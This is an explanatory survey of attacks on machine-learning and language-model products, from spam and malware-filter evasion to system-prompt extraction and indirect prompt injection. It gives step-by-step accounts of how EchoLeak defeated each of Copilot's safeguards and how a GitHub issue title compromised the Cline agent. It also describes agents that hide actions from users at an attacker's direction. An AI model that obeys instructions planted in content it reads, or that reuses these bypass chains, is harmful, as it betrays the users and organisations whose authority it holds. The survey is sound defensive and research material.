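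The researchers sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. MITRE records that they picked one score, which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They could then search this surrogate model offline for words that raised the score, such as "asset", or lowered it, such as "unsub". They used the results to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favorably.

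MITRE concludes that the researchers bypassed the protection system, but Proofpoint disputes how much they achieved. Proofpoint says the score they copied was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it did not scan for viruses. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not match it. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The researchers clearly showed that outsiders could copy the score, but it is much less certain how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

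Proofpoint recommended that customers set the filter to reject mail to nonexistent addresses, which stops the bounces. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers, which does not affect how well the filter works. Both fixes limit what outsiders can see without changing the model, but each customer had to change its own settings.

### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make the software accept almost any malicious program, and it explained the method in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

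The researchers installed the product on their own computer and switched on detailed logging. The log showed a score for every file, from −1000 for the most malicious to 1000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of a well-known hacking tool scored −852. The researchers learned more about the design from patents and public talks.

The product also included the model in an encrypted file, whose key was in the program's code. (Models stored on a user's device are a separate access channel.) The researchers wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function, so they could test files as often as they liked. They found that the model reduced each file to 7,000 features, many of which depended on whether the file contained particular strings of text. Anyone can add text to a program, while most of its other features are hard to change without breaking it.

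They still had to find out which text the model associated with harmless programs. They got a clue from a second mechanism in the product, which compared each file with a few dozen families of programs and could overrule the neural network. One of the families was a popular online game, and the researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to recognize it. They bought the game, extracted its text and added the text to the end of the hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to 999.

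The same addition worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that the attack took little effort at either rate, because an unskilled attacker could carry it out without rewriting the malware.

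MITRE attributes the bypass to the second mechanism overruling the first, but in Skylight Cyber's account the neural network itself gave the wrong score, so removing the second mechanism would not have fixed the problem. The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the approved families, but decided this was unlikely to work because the comparison used thousands of features. They used the list of approved families only to choose the game.

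BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and described a three-part fix. It added tampering checks to the code that reads files, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance sent out the patch automatically on July 21, three days after the disclosure. BlackBerry later asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the business edition, but Skylight Cyber reported on September 7 that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

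The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings that Skylight Cyber had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar tricks. It advised customers to add other layers of protection, such as a scanner on the mail server.

### Identifying the model behind a product

Language-model products rarely print a score, but their answers can show which model they use, and so where an attacker can practice unnoticed.

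Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. A developer can give it a false name in the system prompt, and models often misidentify themselves. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested the question on a range of models, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4. Such mistakes are usually a side effect of distillation.

LLMmap is a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from how it responds to a fixed set of questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model even when the system prompt changes. A wrong answer can be as useful as a right one, as long as the model gives it consistently. The tool turns each question and answer into a list of numbers and passes them to a small neural network, which predicts the most likely model.

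To test LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues simulated many applications with different system prompts and levels of randomness. Some of the applications retrieved documents. None of the prompts used for testing were used for training. LLMmap identified the right one of 42 model versions 95.3% of the time with eight questions and 90% of the time with three. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for a Llama model that it confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

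The tool's training data included all 42 of those versions. To identify new models, the tool can also compare answers with a database of fingerprints, to which anyone can add a model without retraining the network. This method was right 81.2% of the time for models that the network had not trained on.

Customized models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 models derived from other models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11. If the invoice assistant ran on a fine-tuned model, an attacker might only be able to narrow its parent down to a short list.

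Developers can make fingerprinting harder, but only to a point. Pasquini and colleagues replaced two revealing kinds of answer, refusals and statements about the model's identity. This cut the tool's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other questions largely restored it. Randomly chosen everyday requests also identified models well, though it took more of them. A product cannot refuse all such requests and still be useful, unless its job is narrow. The invoice assistant, for example, could reasonably decline to discuss anything but invoices.

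### Getting the system prompt from the model's answers

The system prompt often contains much of a developer's work. *PSM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect such prompts, calls them the core intellectual property of many commercial products. A competitor who obtains one can build a similar product on the same model. A recovered prompt also shows an attacker what rules the model follows. If the invoice assistant's prompt said to skip the usual checks on bills under $500, a dishonest employee could tell an accomplice to send several bills below that amount. The employee could also paste the prompt into their own tests on the provider's API, making those tests much more like the real product.

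However, the system prompt gives an attacker no permissions unless the developer has put passwords or keys in it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for developers, warns against putting them there. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), OWASP also says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

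Evidence from real products supports that advice. Serpa and colleagues cite public collections of the system prompts of more than 30 AI products. They also cite HouYi, a 2023 attack that worked on 31 of 36 commercial applications and stole the hidden prompts of some.

Many developers add an instruction telling the model to keep its prompt secret. Serpa and colleagues tested such an instruction on 363 models. They gave each one a random code of 16 letters and digits and told it never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, guided by a person, then tried to persuade each model to reveal its code, and succeeded with 296 of them (82%). There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, too many to guess, so a correct answer proves a leak. But a single leak was enough to count, so some of these models might refuse most of the time. The results also don't show that the other 67 models are safe, because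 50 were still awaiting a result and the researchers had dropped 17.

It is harder to tell whether an attacker has recovered a whole prompt, because the model may have made up the text. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports success against all 41 commercial models tested, counting an extraction as successful if repeated attempts by different methods produced similar text. Yet a model can be consistently wrong, as LLMmap's questions about identity show, and in 26.8% of cases the models named the wrong developer. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the recovered prompts were accurate. The evidence is stronger for the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers compared one extracted prompt with a copy that others had obtained from the product's code, and the two closely matched in meaning, though not in wording.

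In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves, so they could compare the recovered text with the original. Telling four leading models not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of what an attacker recovered by only 6.0%. A longer instruction that described the known kinds of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

These instructions are weak because every request has to include the prompt for the model to follow it, and only training keeps the model from repeating the text. An attacker can keep trying, and if an instruction failed just 2% of the time, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A program that checks each answer for passages from the prompt is more dependable, though it can miss a paraphrase.

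A prompt is safer if leaking it would do little harm. The developer of the invoice assistant can keep passwords in the software that looks up payments and out of the model's input. The same software can enforce the spending limit, so an employee who learns the limit still cannot exceed it.

### Working backward from probabilities

An attacker who can see logprobs may get clues about a hidden prompt without persuading the model to reveal anything. Suppose the prompt tells the model to be formal. The model may begin its answer with "Hello" with or without that instruction, but the probability of "Dear" might be 0.20 with it and 0.01 without it.

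Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the first model's probabilities for a single next token. It exactly reconstructed 27% of the prompts sent to a small Llama 2 model. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities for many tokens in a row, because some parts of a prompt may affect only later parts of the answer.

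Collecting so many probabilities would normally cost too much. Nazir and colleagues reduced the cost by using the constraint behind the last-layer attacks, which is that a model's scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the model's width. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 logprobs per token contain the same information as all 100,277, so collecting them for 21 tokens costs less than the old method did for one.

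The table shows how well the new method worked on the chat version of Llama 2. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of words two texts share.

| Hidden text | Recovered exactly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the training data | 51% | 79 |
| Requests to write code | 60% | 85 |
| Requests to a chat assistant | 13% | 39 |
| System prompts, first collection | Not reported | 8 |
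| System prompts, second collection | Not reported | 11 |

The 60% figure applies to requests for code. The method did much worse on system prompts, which are usually what an attacker wants. Nazir and colleagues think this is because developers train models not to reveal their system prompts. The method was also much less accurate on models it had not been trained on.

The attack doesn't work on most products, because it needs thousands of logprobs from an interface that also inserts a hidden prompt, and a chat window returns none. Companies that resell a model through an API with their own instructions added are at greater risk, but they can block the attack by removing the logit bias option.

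### Products that return only a verdict

Spam, fraud and moderation filters often tell the user only whether an input passed, which is at most one bit of information. A score with 999 possible values, like the one in Proofpoint's headers, can carry about as much information as ten pass-or-fail answers.

Most verdicts tell an attacker even less than one bit. If a filter passes 99% of messages, an attacker who sends an ordinary message already expects it to pass. The average information in an answer is

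−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

which means that 12 such answers are worth about one bit. An attacker can learn more from each answer by sending messages that are as likely to fail as to pass. But the filter then flags half of them, and the company may suspend the account.

Suppose a service flags half of an attacker's messages and suspends an account after three flags. Each account then lasts for six messages on average. If a new account costs $3, each message costs 50 cents. The 3,591 queries that a HopSkipJump search typically took would use about 600 accounts and cost about $1,800.

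Delaying answers slows an attack because each query in a search usually depends on the answer to the previous one. If every answer took an hour, 3,591 queries would take about five months. Attackers can shorten this by sending some queries in batches, but a batch is easier to notice.

Facebook's spam filter, a case study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), combines several of these obstacles. It has several layers, each using both machine learning and other methods. The first layers stop attacks that rely on large numbers of messages, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Because the outcome is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer cannot easily tell what caused it.

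Such obstacles may be one reason why published attacks look more effective than they are. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that the attacks work less well on real cloud services than in earlier studies, which had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers had tested the attacks.

Lockouts and delays also affect honest users. A shop cannot wait an hour to learn whether a card payment is fraudulent, and a customer whose account is wrongly suspended will want to know why. Lockouts and delays also do little to protect products that attackers can install on their own computers. In another ATLAS case, researchers had Kaspersky's antivirus software scan a collection of malicious and clean files, and used its verdicts to train a surrogate. The main model ran on Kaspersky's servers, but the researchers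 could learn from the software on their own computer which features of a file it examined. They then altered malicious files to mislead the surrogate, and most of these files also got past the real product. The attack relied on both the verdicts and the knowledge of the features.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on adversarial examples relies on gradients, which show how a model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely use gradients, because they choose the method that works with the least effort. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry had already said that "real attackers guess".

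The researchers, some of whom work in industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, for counterexamples. They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

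They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, since a criminal may prefer to send 288 more and save a few days' work. Yet of the 88 papers they reviewed on attacking or defending machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labor.

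The crimes that ATLAS records fit this pattern. One group of fraudsters bought face photos on a black market, turned them into video with ready-made software, and got past a tax system's facial recognition. A man in California claimed unemployment benefits under stolen identities using photos of himself in wigs, and an identity-checking service accepted some of them. Researchers carried out ATLAS's more technical attacks, including the Proofpoint, Cylance and Kaspersky cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly observes that when academics attack production systems, it is often unclear who would carry out the attack in real life.

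But the phishing data includes only pages that the model was uncertain about. A well-made adversarial page would leave the model confident that it was harmless, so nobody would have sent it for review. An incident database has the same gap, because victims seldom know how an attacker got past a filter. The authors say that they cannot yet prove their claim.

The evidence since then is mixed. Check Point Research found plain-language instructions meant for an AI model in a malicious program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, in June 2025. The program's author was deliberately attacking a model analyzing the file but did not need gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) again says there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this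 and adds no new incidents.

The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that real attackers do not always use simple methods. The companies behind them did not need gradients either, but they searched systematically and on a large scale because the expected gain justified the effort.

Whether criminals use gradients may also matter less than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could run much the same search with random changes instead. A researcher's gradient attack can reveal a weakness that a criminal then finds by a simpler method or reads about. Once Skylight Cyber had published its method, using it required no knowledge of machine learning.

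The economic argument also depends on the cost of skilled work, and AI agents are making some of that work cheaper. In the 2021 contest, experts spent their own time deciding what to try next. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that makes these decisions itself, using a record of which approaches have worked on the target so far, and it had only 20 attempts per model.

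## Reaching a model through the content a product reads

Unlike a dishonest employee, a dishonest supplier cannot log in to query the invoice assistant, but does write some of the documents it reads. If the supplier hides instructions in an invoice, the assistant's model may follow them. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, places instructions in content that a model will later read on someone else's behalf. The content can be an email, a web page, a file, a calendar entry or the response of an outside tool. Zhou and colleagues call this attacker a content injector. The attacker typically aims to take over the model's task, extract private data from its context, corrupt its answers or run up its owner's costs.

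Criminals are now developing tools for indirect prompt injection attacks on AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Alibaba Cloud has also used the method, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026). It sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this to counter abuse and says it will stop.

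### Why a model follows a document

Suppose one of the printers' invoices contains a sentence, in white text on a white background, saying that the printers have a new bank account and that the assistant should draft the next payment to it. A person who opens the PDF sees nothing unusual, but the software that extracts the text picks up the sentence, and the sentence's tokens end up in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

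Only its training leads a model to distinguish instructions from the content it reads. A developer can put markers around an invoice and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are also tokens, so whether they work depends on the same training.

Programmers largely fixed SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, by sending commands and data separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no fixed structure that software could check in the same way. Removing every instruction from an invoice would not work either. Legitimate invoices ask customers to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number, and the assistant is useful partly because it understands such requests.

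### Borrowing the victim's authority

The supplier cannot open the company's accounts, but the assistant can, because it acts on the employee's behalf. If the model follows the hidden sentence, the accounting software receives an ordinary request from an authorized product. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its permissions.

The supplier usually sees no output, and does not know what the employee will ask, whether the application will retrieve the invoice for that question, or whether the model followed the instructions in it. The supplier cannot learn any of this by practicing through the provider's API, even with fine-tuning losses.

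Some attacks need no answer. A supplier who wants a payment will notice when the money arrives. Stealing data is harder, because the data has to get back to the supplier somehow. The possible harm therefore depends on what the developer has connected to the model:

| What the assistant can do | What a successful injection could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read this supplier's invoices and answer questions | A false total, or an answer that leaves out a duplicate bill |
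| Search other suppliers' invoices and past payments | Private data in the model's context, though not yet in the supplier's hands |
| Load web images or send messages | Private data sent to the supplier |
| Draft payments | A draft to the wrong account, which a person may approve |

Consumers are giving AI agents access to more and more of their accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the security company Menlo, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. This access gives attackers more to steal. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, that let an attacker steal whatever the victim had shared in the chat and the contents of any connected app. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched the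 victim's email from Gmail and passed it to the attacker while answering an ordinary question.

The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats this as the main danger of the method, because a web page or shared document that an attacker poisons once may affect every agent that reads it. An email that worked on only one inbox in 1,000 would still compromise about ten if sent to 10,000.

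### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal that information by sending an employee one email. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The attacker had no account with the victim's organization and could not query Copilot. Microsoft had several safeguards, and according to Reddy and Gujral each one failed for a different reason:

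1. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers phrased their email as a normal business request to a human reader, and the classifier let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email alongside internal documents. Nothing kept a stranger's text apart from the company's own files. The email told Copilot to place sensitive details inside a web address in its answer, and not to mention the email.
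3. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognized only one way of writing a link. The researchers used another.
4. A link would have required a click. The researchers therefore used the address of an image, because the chat window loaded images automatically.
5. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, so it passed the request, with the data inside, to the attacker's server.

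Reports call the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The term is slightly misleading, since the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and knew of no attack that had harmed a customer. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

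Reddy and Gujral consider EchoLeak the first prompt injection that extracted real data from a production system, but this is debatable because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot. In February 2024, a researcher showed that an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak required no click, and it worked even though Microsoft had known about this kind of attack for almost a year.

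As part of the repair, Microsoft stripped embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming email. It also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These options are more thorough, but when Copilot can't use outside email, it can't summarize a customer's complaint.

Data can also leave in the web addresses an agent visits. ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent put data from the inbox into a web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

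*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, January 2026) described an attack that needed no web address. Researchers at Miggo Security put instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini an innocent question about their schedule, it wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' configurations, the person who sent the invitation could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw. To stop such leaks, a developer has to consider every place where the product can write and an outsider can read, including calendars, shared documents and the web.

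### The Cline incident of 2026

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. The attack on Cline, a popular AI coding tool, did reach real users. The attacker got in through an AI agent that most of those users had probably never heard of.

Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem. On December 21, 2025, they added an AI agent, based on Claude, to read and respond to new issues. Khan's *Clinejection* explains that the agent had broad privileges and any GitHub user could reach it. It could run commands and edit files, although sorting bug reports requires neither. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in an issue's title and have the agent carry them out.

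The agent did not hold the keys for publishing Cline, but its job shared a cache of files with the jobs that published nightly test versions. An attacker could use the agent to plant files in the cache, wait for a publishing job to load them, and steal that job's keys. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this could compromise the official releases as well as the test versions.

Khan published his findings on February 9, 2026, after the developers had not responded to his reports. On February 17, someone with a Cline publishing key released a tampered version that also installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The vulnerable agent was gone by then, but at least one key still worked. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the tampered version stayed available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in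 to a single GitHub issue with an injection in its title.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases the number in its title on roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered version. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and some people may have downloaded it twice.

The incident did not require a new weakness in the model. If the agent had only been able to label issues and post comments, the same title could have produced a wrong label or a silly comment. The agent also started automatically whenever someone opened an issue, so no user was there to notice anything odd.

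### How often current agents obey

Benchmarks from 2024 showed that agents were vulnerable to fixed lists of injections. Developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks, so recent tests use people or programs that keep looking for new ones.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI companies and British and American government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for their urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies,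 the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. But they could see the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while the supplier would know neither the conversation nor the action. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

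An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate with 100 attempts would have been about 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and that repeated attempts help less in those.

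Gray Swan turned the best attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic gives recent results in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | Not stated | Not stated | 9.2% |

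Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special defenses against injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content.

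These numbers can change without any change to the model. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The later system card reports 4.8%, based on results that covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, under slightly different testing conditions.

Attacks succeed much more often when a program adapts them. Gray Swan's Shade is an attacking agent that learns from its successes and failures. The next table shows Fable 5.1's results against Shade and in a separate browser test, which used attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The added defenses were probes that inspect incoming content for injections and, in the browser test only, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

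| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with added defenses | Scenarios with a success, with added defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Clicking and typing on a screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
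| Web browser, prepared attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The stronger version of Shade differed from the older one only in its training, which was longer and included more varied attacks. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, and the stronger one in 90.93%. A low success rate may therefore show only that the attacker was weak. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real life, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows the target that well and risks discovery with every attempt.

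Most of Fable 5.1's failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a classifier flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger Shade, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the requests were not divided at random, and those passed on may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The classifier is meant to guard against malicious users, but by sending requests to the older model, it left honest users more exposed to malicious documents.

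Comparing companies by such tests is risky. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Shade, warns that the attacker had trained against Claude models, so its results for different models may not be comparable.

Attacks can also do damage when they fail. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several families of models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant models, at 8.4%, but it completed only 52.6% of its ordinary work correctly when the content contained an attack, down from 75.0%. That disruption might be enough for some attackers, such as a supplier who only wants to delay a company's payments.

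### Signs, objects and sounds

A model can also take in content through cameras and microphones, and anyone within their range can add to that content. MITRE calls this Physical Environment Access. The attacker doesn't need an account or an email address. A sign by the road can affect every vehicle that passes. The attacker doesn't get the model's output but can watch what the vehicle does.

Attackers can also use sound that people nearby may not notice. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues played spoken commands to voice assistants as ultrasound, which people could not hear. The electronics in the microphones converted the ultrasound back into ordinary speech signals, and the assistants carried out the commands.

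Early attacks on road-sign recognition used stickers or patterns to make a model mistake one sign for another. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can also read text in an image, so an attacker can write instructions on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that control drones and vehicles. Their method first searches for the wording that most strongly affects the model's decision, then adjusts the sign's color, size and position. In simulated driving, the signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases. They then printed signs and placed them in the path of a small robotic car that used GPT-4o to make decisions, and the car followed the signs in more than 87% of trials.

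The experiment does not show that driverless taxis would do the same. It used a general-purpose model to make the driving decisions, whereas commercial vehicles usually compare what their cameras see with maps and other sensors. But the sign exploits the same weakness as the invoice. The car has to read signs to drive properly, and the model cannot reliably tell a road authority's sign from a stranger's. A separate rule in the vehicle's software, such as never moving toward a detected obstacle, would still apply regardless of the sign.

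### Training and filters

The usual defense is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside content, then add a filter that looks for them. Both help. With probes, the success rate of the stronger version of Shade against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios because it had 200 attempts at each.

Defenses also tend to look better when their developers test them than when someone attacks them seriously. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), in which attacks designed for particular defenses easily defeated some whose reported attack success rate was zero. For the same reason, The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes too far. It refers to a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Fable 5.1 had a similar result, with no successful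 attacks in 110 scenarios. Those scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks, but even if they had been, a model with a true failure rate of 2.7% would get through all 110 without a failure about 5% of the time. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Stricter filters block more attacks but also more harmless content. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of invoices, a company that receives 1,000 a month has to check ten of them by hand, which is tolerable. At the same error rate, a coding agent that reads thousands of files a day would stop far more often.

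The timing of detection also matters. The agent Manus recognized hidden instructions in emails and warned its user about them. But when researchers at Salt Labs disguised some instructions with an unusual encoding, Manus decoded and ran them. According to TechRadar, it warned the user only after the code had run. The company has fixed this flaw. A filter that checks content before the agent can act on it would have been safer than one that reports what the agent has done.

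### Separating content from authority

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey the invoice and limits what can happen when it does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose a system called CaMeL that splits the work between two models and ordinary software. Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to draft a payment for the printers' latest invoice:

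1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program: find the invoice, read the amount, get the bank account, draft the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To read the amount, it gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the value requested.
3. The software records where each value came from. Before it calls a tool, it checks the values against rules that the developer has written. One rule might be that the account number in a payment must come from the company's own vendor records.

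The hidden sentence in the invoice can mislead only the second model. It cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It also cannot change the bank account, because software enforces the rule regardless of the invoice's wording. It could still make the second model return the wrong amount, so the developer might add a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order. CaMeL also cannot stop an invoice from distorting a summary that a person then reads and believes.

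This protection makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a 2024 collection of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. The loss is larger than average for some kinds of work. For example, an employee might say, "Do what the printers ask in their last email." The planning model cannot write that program without knowing what the email says, but letting the email determine the steps would put its sender in control again. Someone also has to write the rules and update them whenever the company's procedures change.

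Simpler designs remove something an attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The invoice assistant has all three, so under this rule a person should supervise it. Alternatively, the developer could split it into two agents. One would read the invoices and fill in a form with fixed fields for the date, amount and invoice number. The other would have access to the accounts and would see the form but not the invoices. Staff could then no longer ask one assistant about both the wording of an invoice and the payment history.

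The case for such designs rests more on reasoning about how they work than on experience. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defenses on production services less than half as often as attacks. The reasoning is still strong where it applies, because a better-worded invoice may get past a filter but cannot give an agent a permission that the software never granted.

### Asking a person

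Most products that let a model act on outside content rely on human approval at some point. ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*, a Japanese overview from 2026, describes such approval as the common element in vendors' responses. OpenAI warns users before ChatGPT opens an unverified web address, and the code editor VS Code shows a confirmation prompt before its agent fetches an unknown one.

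Approval is a weak defense if people have to give it too often. Suppose an employee approves 200 of the assistant's payment drafts a week, and one draft in 10,000 is fraudulent. They will see about one fraudulent draft a year, and few people would still be reading closely when it arrives. Agents that write code may ask for permission many times an hour. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the probes and a classifier to stop actions that look dangerous. This spares the user many decisions, but the classifier is itself a model, and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

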